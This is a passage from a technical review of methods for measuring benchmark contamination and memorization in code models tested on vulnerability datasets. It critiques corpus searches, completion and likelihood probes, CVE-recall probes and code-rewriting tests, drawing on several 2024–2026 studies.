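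Zhou and colleagues used MinHash with pairs of tokens and a threshold of 0.7, and two people then checked each match. For the repair set, the software flagged 21 matches and the reviewers confirmed 14, or 0.7% of the items. For a Devign set of about 2,730 functions, they confirmed seven, or 0.3%.

These figures probably underestimate exposure. The search compared benchmark items with whole files, so it would have missed most functions inside longer files. It also covered only source files, so it could not show how often the advisories or fixes appeared elsewhere. The reviewers allowed minor additions and deletions when identifying duplicates, so some of the 14 matches could be to the patched version.

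License filtering lowers the figures further. BigCode's *The Stack*, which documents the collection behind StarCoder, reports that version 1.1 dropped three weaker copyleft licenses, including the LGPL. QEMU uses mainly the GPL and FFmpeg mainly the LGPL, so the collection should have excluded both projects in the public Devign data. The seven matches may come from copies that other projects had relicensed or left without a license. A commercial developer that didn't filter by license could have trained on both projects in full.

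Searching for repositories can suggest much more contamination than searching for individual benchmark items. Ramos and colleagues checked whether the projects behind five bug benchmarks were in The Stack, and found 80% of those behind Defects4J, a set of Java bugs. Zhou and colleagues searched for individual items from a later release of Defects4J and found two out of 483, or 0.4%. Both results can be correct, because a repository can be in a corpus without the relevant fix, as Ramos and colleagues note, and an item search can miss code that is there. Anyone who reports a contamination rate needs to say which kind of search produced it.

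A low average leakage rate can also hide a benchmark that leaked completely. Zhou and colleagues found all 40 items of QuixBugs, a set of short buggy programs, in training data that included a copy of the benchmark from GitHub. A vulnerability dataset could leak in the same way, along with its labels, whatever the license of the original code.

A tester with a list of matches can score those items separately. Zhou and colleagues did this for APPS, a set of programming problems. StarCoder-7B solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on its first attempt and 0.9% of the others. Both scores are very low, and the gap doesn't measure the effect of leakage alone, because problems that people often copy to GitHub may be easier. The seven or 14 matches in the vulnerability sets would be too few for a useful comparison.

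### The Common Crawl search

To find out whether commercial models had been exposed to PrimeVul, Evertz and colleagues searched the Common Crawl snapshots named in the GPT-3 paper for web addresses of PrimeVul's repositories. They found no matches and concluded that data like PrimeVul's was probably not part of the pretraining mix. They also asked seven models to complete PrimeVul functions and commit messages, without success, but such reconstruction tests raise separate questions.

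The search does not support that conclusion for the seven models they tested. The GPT-3 snapshots run only to 2019, while the tested versions were released in 2024 and 2025, and five came from companies other than OpenAI. PrimeVul also draws on CVEfixes, which runs to at least June 2021, so some of its fixes didn't exist when Common Crawl collected those pages. PrimeVul itself, with its labels, came out in 2024.

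Repository code can also come from sources other than a web crawl. The compilation by Evertz and colleagues includes Codex, which OpenAI trained on 159 GB of code from GitHub in addition to GPT-3's data. StarCoder2's source code came from Software Heritage. A search of Common Crawl would not have found either collection. A search by repository address would also miss a copy of the same function in another project, or an advisory on another website.

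The complete lack of matches is odd, because PrimeVul covers 755 projects, according to *VulAgent* (2025), and many of them are famous. Evertz and colleagues call their findings surprising. Running the same query on a few GitHub pages known to be in those snapshots would show whether it can find a match at all. If it can, the result is good evidence that GPT-3's crawl data didn't include these projects' own repository pages, but almost no evidence about a model trained several years later.

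## Testing whether a model can reproduce the code or recall the fix

Seven language models failed to complete any functions or commit messages from PrimeVul, and Evertz and colleagues then searched Common Crawl. Completion tests like this, known as memorization probes, are useful when a developer keeps its training data private, because the tester needs only the model. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage has almost certainly seen it, but a failure is harder to interpret.

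### The PrimeVul reconstruction test

In a completion probe, the tester cuts an item in half, gives the model the first half and asks for the rest. Evertz and colleagues did this with 100 commit messages and 100 functions. Each prompt included the project's name and the commit identifier, which should make recall easier. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models.

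They counted exact matches and fuzzy matches, where the words of the two texts had a Jaccard similarity of at least 75%. Every model scored 0 out of 100 on both tasks. Training a model to answer requests can make it less likely to recite text, so they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete commit messages to try to counter this effect. It still didn't reproduce any of the original messages.

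A model's output can share 85% of its distinct words with the original function and still miss the 75% threshold. If each contains 40 distinct words and they have 34 in common, their similarity is 34 / (40 + 40 − 34), or 74%. When a function matches, the tester still has to check the line changed by the fix, as in a corpus search, to see whether the model reproduced the vulnerable or the fixed version.

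Evertz and colleagues call their result "strong evidence that data leakage is unlikely in this case". That goes too far. With 100 items, a true success rate of p gives no successes with probability (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

A model could therefore reproduce about 200 of PrimeVul's 6,968 vulnerable functions and still have a reasonable chance of scoring zero. This limit applies to each model separately. Pooling the results into "0 out of 700" would be misleading, because the models differ and were all tested on the same items. The sampling method also matters, because a random draw of 100 functions from all of PrimeVul would include only about three vulnerable ones.

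Models often fail such tests on functions known to be in their training data. When Meeus and colleagues tested OLMo-3-32B, an open model, on Python functions from its training data, it reproduced 1.6% of them almost verbatim. At that rate, a test of 100 functions would have about a one in five chance of producing no matches. If the rate were 0.3%, a tester would need about 1,000 functions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

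Length also makes reproduction harder. Evertz and colleagues report that 65% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul are longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the missing half would usually be longer than 256. A model that got each token right 99% of the time would reproduce 256 tokens exactly in about 8% of attempts. Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences, but an early mistake can still lead the model to write the rest of the function differently.

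The two tasks also test different kinds of exposure. A model trained only on the latest revision of each repository may have seen many PrimeVul functions but few of the commit messages, and the commit identifier would give it no useful information. Failing to complete a message is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not seen the code.

A model can pass a vulnerability test from memory without being able to recite the code. To get `ethtool_cmis_module_poll()` right, it only has to remember that the corrected line has an asterisk, and it could remember that but still fail to write out the second half of the function. The PrimeVul result is good evidence against widespread verbatim memorization in those seven models, but it doesn't rule out that they remember enough about a fix to change their verdict.

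A tester who repeats the experiment should include some text that the model has almost certainly seen many times, such as the opening of a common software license. If the model can't complete that either, the problem is probably the prompt. Scoring only the half that the model had to supply also makes sense, since otherwise the model can earn points by copying the prompt.

### Measuring how predictable the code is

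A likelihood probe can pick up weaker traces of memory, because the model doesn't have to write anything. The tester gives it the complete text and records the probability it assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. The usual summary is the average negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

A lower NLL means the model assigned higher probabilities to the text's tokens. A related method, Min-K%, averages only over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that text outside the training data usually contains a few very low-probability tokens, while text from the training data contains fewer.

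This invented example compares two models on the corrected expression in the ethtool fix. One has never seen the fix and the other has memorized it.

| Token | Probability, fix not seen | Probability, fix memorized |
|---|---|---|
| `sizeof` | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| `(` | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| `*` | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| `rpl` | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| `)` | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **NLL** | **0.34** | **0.11** |
| **Least likely 20% of tokens (one token)** | **1.20** | **0.22** |

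The difference is obvious on five tokens. But if the function has 200 tokens and the model has memorized only the asterisk, the NLL of the whole function falls by less than 0.01, and Min-K%, which averages over 40 tokens, changes by at most 0.03. Testers who want to know whether a model remembers a fix should therefore measure the changed tokens separately.

A third measure, n-gram accuracy, lies between likelihood and completion. The tester gives the model the text up to some point, asks for the next few tokens and checks whether they are exactly right:

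n-gram accuracy = runs predicted exactly / runs attempted

Ramos and colleagues used runs of five tokens, starting from several points in each file. Exact matching can reject code that means the same thing as the original. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B's output was scored as a miss because it put a line break before `self`.

### Why the control matters

Code is repetitive, so a low NLL doesn't show memorization on its own. The 2024 bug-benchmark study by Ramos and colleagues therefore compared benchmark files with files from new GitHub projects. They collected Java and Python repositories from 2024 with more than 100 stars, tried to remove any that overlapped with older projects, and sampled 250 files. These are some of their results for Defects4J, the set of Java bugs:

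| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, new Java code | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, new Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

There is strong evidence that codegen-multi memorized Defects4J. Given the first 11 lines of one excerpt from a Defects4J solution, it wrote the next 12 exactly, including the comments. Llama 3.1 showed only limited signs of memorization, and their strength depends on the comparison. Its NLL was nearly twice as high on new Java code as on Defects4J, but only 1.27 times as high on GitBug-Java, a benchmark of recent bugs. Codegen-multi's NLL was almost four times as high on GitBug-Java as on Defects4J.

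A poorly matched control can reverse the result. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower NLL on the new Python code (0.73) than on BugsInPy, a benchmark of older Python bugs (0.85). The model is unlikely to have memorized projects from 2024 better than well-known older ones, so the new code was probably easier to predict. For a vulnerability test, a good control would be functions from security fixes made after the training cutoff, in the same language and ideally the same projects as the benchmark. Ramos and colleagues had no new C or C++ code, so their figures for a C++ benchmark are hard to interpret.

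They suggest that newer models memorize less because they train on more data. Their regression associates larger training sets with higher NLL, but it pools models from different families, and they say elsewhere that NLLs are not directly comparable across families. All of these models are now old, so their results shouldn't be used to rule out memorization in current models.

The study also measured only the fixed files. These differ from the buggy files by a few lines, so a model whose training data included the buggy version but not the fix would also assign the fixed file a high probability. A tester can address this by comparing the probabilities of the two versions at the point where they differ. For the ethtool bug, the tester would give the model everything up to `sizeof(` and measure how much more probable `*rpl` is than `rpl`. A higher probability for `*rpl` could come from general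 training on C, so this test also needs unseen fixes as a control.

### How well likelihood probes find a known fix

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether likelihood probes can detect fixes known to be in the training data. It applies NLL, Min-K% and two other methods to three open models on six bug-fixing benchmarks. The paper treats all three models as trained on The Stack v2, but StarCoder's data came from the earlier Stack, so the results for StarCoder2 are the safest to use.

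The AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen seen item a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. For StarCoder2 on fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of Python bugs, NLL had an AUC of 0.47 and Min-K% had 0.51, so neither was useful. In one of these fixes, a developer had replaced the number `1` with the variable `right`, and the code's scores before and after the change were almost identical.

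The same methods did much better at detecting whether a whole repository was in the training data, with AUCs of 0.77 for NLL and 0.81 for Min-K%. Some of that difference may come from the age of the code, because the unseen repositories were mostly newer projects. A likelihood probe may show that a model was trained on the Linux kernel without showing whether it was trained on a particular fix, such as the addition of a missing asterisk.

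Many commercial models can't be tested with likelihood probes, which need probabilities for text that the tester supplies. Their interfaces return only text, or give probabilities only for tokens that the model generates. N-gram accuracy can work with text alone, although a chat model may add an explanation or reformat the code.

*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) gives some reason to trust n-gram tests when the exposure is heavy. The researchers took 600 multiple-choice questions that a model had answered wrongly, trained it on 300 of them, and checked whether several methods could tell the two halves apart. An n-gram method reached F1 scores of 82–100% across four models and two benchmarks. A method that needs less computation, which cut away most of the question and checked whether the model could still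 answer, scored only 51–71%, compared with the 67% that flagging all 600 questions would have scored.

The questions weren't about code, and the models trained on them for ten passes. A security fix that appeared only once in a huge training set would be much harder to detect.

### Remembering what the code does

Meeus and colleagues counted near-verbatim copies as well as what they call functional memorization, where an exposed model reproduced a function's logic in different wording and a comparison model could not.

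To compare behavior, they had a coding agent write about ten test inputs for each function and run both versions on them:

functional similarity = inputs with identical results / inputs tested

The versions had to produce the same results on at least 80% of the inputs, counting return values, errors, changed data and files written. In one example, the exposed model's function shared little text with the original but still met this threshold, while the comparison model's function matched on none of the inputs.

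Text matching missed more than 90% of the functions that this method flagged, so a completion probe like the one for PrimeVul would miss most of them too. Larger models memorized more, with the rate for OLMo-3-32B 20–70% higher than for the 7B version. Models were also more likely to memorize functions with many similar variants in the training data, which could matter for vulnerable code that hundreds of projects have copied.

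The rates in the study don't apply directly to vulnerability datasets. Meeus and colleagues selected functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules a company might want to protect. They also studied leakage in general and didn't examine whether a model remembered the vulnerable or the patched version of a function.

The 80% threshold would make it hard to tell whether a model had reproduced the vulnerable or the patched version of a function. The two versions often behave identically except on a few unusual inputs, so a model's function could match both. A tester would have to include an input that triggers the flaw and look at that result separately. Running the tests also takes time, about two minutes for each Python function and five for each Rust function. A language-model judge is quicker, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best one found only 68% of the functions that testing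 had identified.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

The clearest evidence that recent commercial models can recall public bug fixes comes from ordinary bugs. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026).

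OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Some of them depended on details missing from the description. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and a rough guess at which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced it. OpenAI traced this to Django's release notes. Similarly, an advisory could help a model with a security bug even if the model had not memorized any code.

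OpenAI then searched for contamination automatically by giving GPT-5 each problem's identifier, description, fix and tests, and letting it question another model for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. A judge model graded how much the other model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the other model, and people reviewed the published examples.

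| Model | What it received in the published example | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Problem identifier and part of the description | The exact code change, including a condition the hint didn't mention |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Problem identifier and a summary of the issue | The file, the function, a comment and the code that the fix removed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Problem identifier only | Details of the description and the complete fix, with line numbers |

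The Gemini example is the most relevant to security fixes. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two patterns that check usernames, because the old patterns accepted usernames ending in a line break. The change is about as small as the missing asterisk. The model produced both the old and new versions from an identifier alone, and a model that had memorized the fix wouldn't need to analyze the code.

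The Claude example shows that the model had memorized the buggy code, but not necessarily the repair. The fix only deleted lines, so everything the model quoted was already in the file before the fix, and the model could have learned it from an old copy. The prompt had also described the change.

OpenAI reports that every model it tested could reproduce the fix or specific parts of the description for "certain tasks". This shows that such models memorize some fixes. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of the 500 problems each model could recall, and its search was designed to find the worst cases, so the results don't provide a contamination rate or show how many points each model gained from recall.

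Models probably recall less from most vulnerability datasets than from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified uses a few very popular projects, and many people have copied and discussed its problems under fixed identifiers. PrimeVul covers far more projects, some of them obscure. But security bugs also have fixed identifiers, their CVE numbers, and many websites republish the same advisory. A model may recall a famous vulnerability in widely used software as well as anything in SWE-bench Verified, while a minor one may appear only a few times in the training data.

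OpenAI's findings don't contradict the PrimeVul test either. OpenAI tested newer models on better-known problems, and GPT-5 had the answer and could keep trying different questions, whereas Evertz and colleagues used fixed prompts. Running an adaptive search on PrimeVul, along with an equal number of fixes from after the cutoff, would help show which of these differences matters.

The results also depend on the benchmark. The same search found fewer and less serious cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

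### Asking for the CVE number

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about security fixes. The study gave Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro pre-fix code for 100 CVEs, without the fix, the advisory or any tools. It instructed the models to name the CVE if they recognized that specific case, and otherwise to answer "unknown" rather than guess from the general type of flaw.

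Claude named the correct CVE in 10% of cases and DeepSeek in 8%. A random guess would almost never be right, because there are so many CVE numbers. With only 100 cases, Claude's true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%. When He and colleagues replaced names in the code with meaningful alternatives, both models fell to 1%. The models had apparently relied on names, such as function and variable names, which also appear in advisories. Other signs of such recall include a case in *RustMizan* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Pro named a CVE while working on a task.

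As He and colleagues point out, a correct CVE number shows that a model is familiar with the case, and a failure to give the number doesn't rule out exposure. A correct number doesn't show that the model remembers the fix. Their tests used only vulnerable code. A tester could also show the model the patched version in a separate session. If the model gives the same CVE number both times, its memory may not distinguish the two versions.

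The "unknown" option reduces guessing but may hide weak memories. It's worth running the probe with and without it, and reporting wrong answers as well as correct ones. Ten correct answers and no wrong ones would suggest that the model answers only when it recognizes a case. If there were also 90 wrong answers, the ten correct ones would still be evidence of memory, but an answer other than "unknown" would be very weak evidence that the model recognized that function.

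### Asking where the fix is, or which version is real

Testers can also ask for other parts of a fix. Each kind of question has its own way of producing correct answers without memory.

| Question | What to give the model | How it could succeed without memory | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the fix? | The CVE number and project, without code | Guessing a well-known file or reading hints in the prompt | CVEs from after the cutoff in the same projects |
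| Which version is vulnerable? | Both versions, in random order | Understanding the code | Similar pairs from after the cutoff |
| Which repair did the project use? | The real repair and another that works equally well | Preferring the more common style | Similar choices from after the cutoff |
| What is the label? | The dataset's identifier for the item, without code | Chance, or knowing that one label is more common | Equal numbers of each label |

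Partial answers are useful when a test asks a model where a vulnerability is. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test on SWE-bench Verified in which experts split each bug description into pieces and revealed them gradually, from general to specific, to a model that couldn't see the repository. The researchers recorded whether the model recalled nothing useful, the affected file or symbol, the logic of the repair, or the actual patch or tests. A vulnerability evaluation could use the same scale and start by giving the model only the CVE number. The official description should come later or not at all, because it often names the file and function.

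To decide whether a model does better than guessing, the tester first has to measure how often it guesses correctly. Wu and colleagues do this in their own test for whether a model has seen a repository. They give it code up to an unusual word and count how often it supplies that word, then compare the count with its success rate on repositories from after the cutoff. If a model has a guessing rate of P₀, the probability of at least k correct answers out of n is:

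p-value = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n−i)

Suppose a model answers 6 of 20 questions correctly. If the guessing rate is 10%, chance alone would produce a score this high only about 1% of the time. If the rate is 20%, it would do so about 20% of the time, and the score would be weak evidence of memorization. Wu and colleagues found that the best settings for the guessing rate were about 8% for Python and 20% for Java, so using one rate for every language could make guessing look like memorization. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but twenty questions about the same file would not be.

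Guessing between two versions is right 50% of the time on average. With 100 pairs, a model would need at least 59 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level. But a model that understands C should identify `sizeof(rpl)` as the fault without having seen the fix, so beating 50% doesn't show recall. Testing for recall requires comparing the model's score with the one it gets on equally difficult pairs from after the training cutoff.

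Offering two correct repairs largely removes that advantage. `sizeof(*rpl)` and `sizeof(rpl[0])` give the same size, so understanding the bug doesn't reveal which one the kernel developers chose. However, a model might choose the first because it is much more common in C. Repairs that could reasonably have taken several forms would make better test items.

A simpler probe tests whether a model can recall a case's label. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models the names of cases in the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of Java security tests, and asked whether each case was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 got 51.6% right, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%, all close to chance. This suggests the models couldn't recall the labels from names like `BenchmarkTest00171`. They might still have recognized the code, which the probe didn't show them.

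## Testing whether scores survive changes to the code

He and colleagues found that two models recognized far fewer CVEs after the names in the code were changed. A tester can apply a similar check to a whole vulnerability benchmark by rewriting each function to look different but behave the same, then seeing whether the model's score falls. A drop may mean that the model relied on having seen the text before, since a model that understands the code should do about as well on both versions.

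In `ethtool_cmis_module_poll()`, the tester could rename the pointer `rpl` to `var1`:

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | `sizeof(rpl)` | `sizeof(var1)` |
| Patched | `sizeof(*rpl)` | `sizeof(*var1)` |

The missing asterisk is still the bug, so a model can still find it by analyzing how the code uses pointers. A model that has only memorized the text `sizeof(*rpl)` has less matching text to rely on.

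Other common changes include turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and reversing its condition. Researchers have used such changes to look for memorization since at least 2023, when VJBench-trans applied them to security bugs that models had to repair. *CodeMorph* (2025) used them to test StarCoder on code from The Stack, which the model had trained on. According to *RustMizan*, a benchmark that builds on this work, CodeMorph found an average accuracy drop of 25% on code completion, and a similar study of program repair found up to 49% fewer correct patches. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) applies seven of these changes to test how fragile fine-tuned detectors are.

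Drops this large may be due to memorization, but they may also occur because rewriting can make code harder to understand. A small drop doesn't rule out memorization, since some memorized code can still affect a model's answers after the code is rewritten.

### Checking the changed code

The changed code has to compile, so renaming a function means updating every call to it, often in other files, without changing unrelated things that share its name. *RustMizan*, whose test items are written in Rust, uses Rust's own editing tools to find the right references and restores the original code if a change fails.

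Checking that rewritten code compiles doesn't show that the vulnerability is still there, because `sizeof(rpl)` and `sizeof(*rpl)` both compile. A language model asked to rewrite the faulty function might fix the bug by adding the asterisk, and the dataset would still label the result vulnerable. CodeMorph used language models for the rewriting and relied on people to check that the code still did the same thing.

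The best check is an input that triggers the flaw in the vulnerable version both before and after the change, but doesn't trigger it in the patched version either before or after. A project's ordinary tests usually can't show whether the flaw is still there, since they probably passed before it was fixed. For memory errors in C, the tester should also use a tool that detects the error itself instead of relying on a crash. Moving variables around can change which data an overflow overwrites, so the crash could disappear while the bug remains.

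The RustMizan team applied every change to well-tested Rust packages and confirmed that the packages' own tests still passed. This is good evidence that the changes preserve ordinary behavior, but not that each flaw survives. The team also ran a program-analysis tool on each of two bugs, and the tools distinguished the vulnerable versions from the patched ones. Running such tools on the changed code would be a useful check.

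If a test requires identifying the vulnerable line, its labels must be updated when the code changes, because even one comment inserted above the flaw makes the old line number wrong. RustMizan places a marker comment above each vulnerable line before changing the code, then finds the line's new position from the marker. Some of its changes delete comments, including the markers, so for those it searches for the exact text of the line. If that text occurs more than once in a file, it leaves the file unchanged, which happened in 29 of its 173 test items.

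The changes can also reveal the answer. RustMizan first removes all comments, partly because comments in patched code sometimes mention the CVE. But it then makes many of its edits close to the vulnerable lines. For example, it renames functions and variables within ten lines of them, using names such as `fn_1_abc123`. A model could use these strange names to locate the vulnerability. If the patched versions, which have no vulnerable lines, kept their original names, the strange names would also reveal whether the code is vulnerable. Editing the whole file and treating both versions the same way would be safer.

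File names also need checking. According to documentation from SFU-RSL, the group that hosts RustMizan, the first digit in a sample's file name is 0 if the sample is vulnerable and 1 if it is fixed. The documentation calls this convention "not immediately obvious to LLMs", but a model trained on the documentation might have learned it. Random file names would remove this risk.

### Measuring the largest drop

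Djiré and colleagues, who reported the low memorization advantage for CVEfixes, tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks, six of them for vulnerability detection. They replaced variable names with random ones at five levels, renaming more variables at each level, and collected three answers per level. For tasks that start from a written description instead of code, they reworded the description.

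They expected memory to fail suddenly once the text stopped matching, and understanding to fade more gradually. Their measure, sensitivity, is therefore the largest drop between neighboring levels, where level 0 is the original:

sensitivity = largest value of (score at level j − score at level j + 1)

CVEfixes stayed below 0.1 for every model, while the other five vulnerability benchmarks, including Devign and DiverseVul, ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general vulnerability patterns instead of memorizing individual CVEs.

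These invented scores show why that doesn't follow from low sensitivity alone:

| Level | Sudden fall | Steady fall | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Sensitivity** | **0.43** | **0.10** | **0** |

The models in the first two columns lose almost the same amount overall, 0.49 and 0.50, but one has more than four times the sensitivity of the other. The model in the last column has the best possible sensitivity but may be unable to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it could get these scores by answering "vulnerable" every time.

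A model that understood every function could also have a sensitivity of zero, by scoring 0.90 at every level. Telling the two apart requires the scores themselves, but Djiré and colleagues report only sensitivities for CVEfixes. The low figure does suggest that the models' answers were consistent, though they could still be wrong. If each score is the share of three yes-or-no answers that are right, a model that made a new random guess each time would have an average sensitivity of at least 0.24, because its scores would vary between levels by chance. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) also found no measurable advantage from contamination, in a test on Linux kernel code where the best detection score was only 52.1%, about two points above chance.

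Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that heavy duplication could also explain why a score stays high after the code is changed. A model that has seen many slightly different copies of a function may recognize it even with new variable names, so memorization would still keep its score high. They also note that renaming may not alter some memorized items enough to cause a sudden drop.

A test for memorized CVEs should rename functions as well as variables. Advisories often name the vulnerable function, so a model that had memorized the record for CVE-2025-37791 could still recognize `ethtool_cmis_module_poll` after every variable had been renamed.

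The study's other results also raise doubts about whether sensitivity tracks exposure. The study says StarCoder's training data included the programming problem sets APPS and CodeContests. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS but much lower on its other code-generation benchmarks, so the method detected one known exposure and apparently missed the other. Among the program-repair benchmarks, sensitivity was highest for ConDefects, which its makers designed to avoid leakage. It was lowest for Defects4J, a much older benchmark that Ramos and colleagues found at least one model had memorized. Djiré and colleagues attribute the high sensitivity on ConDefects to the difficulty of its bugs. That is plausible, but it means sensitivity also depends on how hard a task is.

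The CVEfixes result is therefore evidence against one kind of memorization, in which a model recognizes a function only by its exact variable names. It doesn't show that CVEfixes is uncontaminated or that the models understand its vulnerabilities.

### Newer models on changed Rust code

*RustMizan*, from July 2026, tests more recent models. It contains 42 memory-safety CVEs from Rust packages, arranged as 173 programs that compile. Each program contains the whole package, one file or one function, in its vulnerable or patched version. The models worked as agents that could read files, run commands and compile the code. They had to say whether the code was vulnerable, classify the flaw, and name the vulnerable functions and lines.

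Some changes to the code were neutral, such as renamed functions and rewritten loops. Others were misleading, adding comments and names that suggested the code was safe. The main measure for the changed code was line-level F1, which compares the lines a model reports with the lines labeled vulnerable.

| Model | F1 on original code | Effect of neutral changes | Effect of Rust-specific changes | Effect of misleading changes |
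|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2 | −3.5 | +0.8 | −10.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17.5 | −1.1 | −2.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20.2 | +5.0 | −0.6 | −5.5 |

Neutral changes lowered the score by 0.5 points on average, which the team interprets as no overall evidence of contamination. However, three of the four models lost between 1.1 and 3.5 points, and Qwen's 5.0-point gain nearly cancelled their losses. Each model analyzed each program only once, so these differences could be due to chance. The results rule out a collapse like the one CodeMorph reported, but not a modest benefit from memorization.

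The misleading changes lowered the score by 5.6 points on average, or about 27%. This drop matters to anyone using these models on code that an attacker might have written, but it isn't evidence of memorization, because a false comment can also mislead a model about code it has never seen.

The models also had little success on the original programs, so there was little for memory to explain. Answering "vulnerable" every time would score 55%, since 95 of the 173 programs are vulnerable. Gemini scored 57% and Qwen 56%. Claude and GPT did better, at about 65% and 64%.

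### The deliberately contaminated models

To test whether their code changes could expose contamination, the RustMizan team deliberately contaminated three small open models by fine-tuning them on the benchmark. Fine-tuning raised line-level F1 by 47–72 points on the original code, but F1 fell by 44–77 points under the neutral or misleading changes. The team concludes that the changes can reduce the effect of contamination.

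The detailed results show that much of the memory survived. These are the shares of vulnerable programs for which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B named at least one vulnerable function:

| | Original | Neutral changes | Misleading changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the benchmark | 5.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| After training on the benchmark | 86.9% | 71.4% | 69.0% |

After the neutral changes, the trained model still named a vulnerable function in 71.4% of cases but a correct line in only 14.3%, probably because removing comments and inserting code had moved the lines. A model that has memorized the flaw's location as line 214 will be wrong if the flaw is now on line 230, even if it still identifies the function. The large drop in line-level F1 therefore probably comes partly from outdated line numbers.

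Scores on yes-or-no verdicts survived the changes even better. The contaminated Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 100% of the verdicts right on the original code and under both the misleading and the Rust-specific changes. Another contaminated model, Qwen3-4B, went from 94.7% to 95.9% under the misleading changes. Only Llama-3.1-8B got worse, falling from 80.8% to 65.6%.

This is a problem for the team's advice to replace the original code with changed code. Most vulnerability benchmarks ask for a yes-or-no verdict, and on that task two of the three contaminated models did just as well on the changed code. For the four newer models, the team reports only how the changes affected line-level F1, so the results don't show whether remembered verdicts raised those models' scores.

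The control also differs from ordinary pretraining. The team trained every parameter of each model for ten passes over the benchmark, including the answers. In pretraining, a model might see a vulnerable function a few times among trillions of tokens, and the advisory somewhere else, with no answer in the format of the test. The experiment is closest to repeated exposure to a labeled dataset row. It shows that the code changes can disrupt very strong memories of line numbers, but not how well they would reveal a model's weaker memory of a fix described once in its pretraining data.

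Fine-tuning also teaches a model how to answer. Before training, two of the three models had named a vulnerable function in fewer than one in five vulnerable programs, and some of their improvement may come from learning the answer format or patterns in the dataset. Training on half of the CVEs and testing on both halves would separate these effects from memorization of particular items. A more realistic control would use a model with public training data, as CodeMorph did, or mix the code and advisories into a large amount of other text and train on the mixture once.

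### The CVE that Gemini recalled

RustMizan also used an automated tool to search a small subset of the agents' written reasoning for signs of memory, and found one case. While analyzing a version of smallvec, a Rust package for storing lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro named CVE-2018-20991, its advisory number, the affected version and the suspected lines. The prompt contained no mention of an advisory.

CVE-2018-20991 is a real CVE. RustSec's *Possible double free during unwinding in SmallVec::insert_many* (2018) describes it as a bug that could make the program free the same memory twice if an error occurred while it was inserting items. However, it is not one of the 42 CVEs in the benchmark, so Gemini had recalled a different bug from the one it was supposed to find. The package has had several bugs, and RustSec's *Advisories for package 'smallvec'* lists a later buffer overflow in the same `insert_many`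 function. If the overflow was the test item, Gemini recalled a different bug in the correct function.

A memory like this could help the model reach the right verdict but lead it to the wrong lines of code. The memory was also partly prompted, because the answer form asked for the model's "thought process, recall, and explanation". A tester who wants to know how often models volunteer such memories should leave "recall" out of the form.

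One case from a small subset isn't enough to estimate a rate. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of model sessions found no explicit reliance on CVE records, descriptions or patches. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can use memorized information without mentioning it in its output.

### What renaming takes away

Names in code help both people and models understand it. In an example from *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o recognized a program as the game Minesweeper when it contained names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. Without those names, it described the code line by line and never identified the game. A worse summary would not be surprising even if GPT-4o had never seen the program before.

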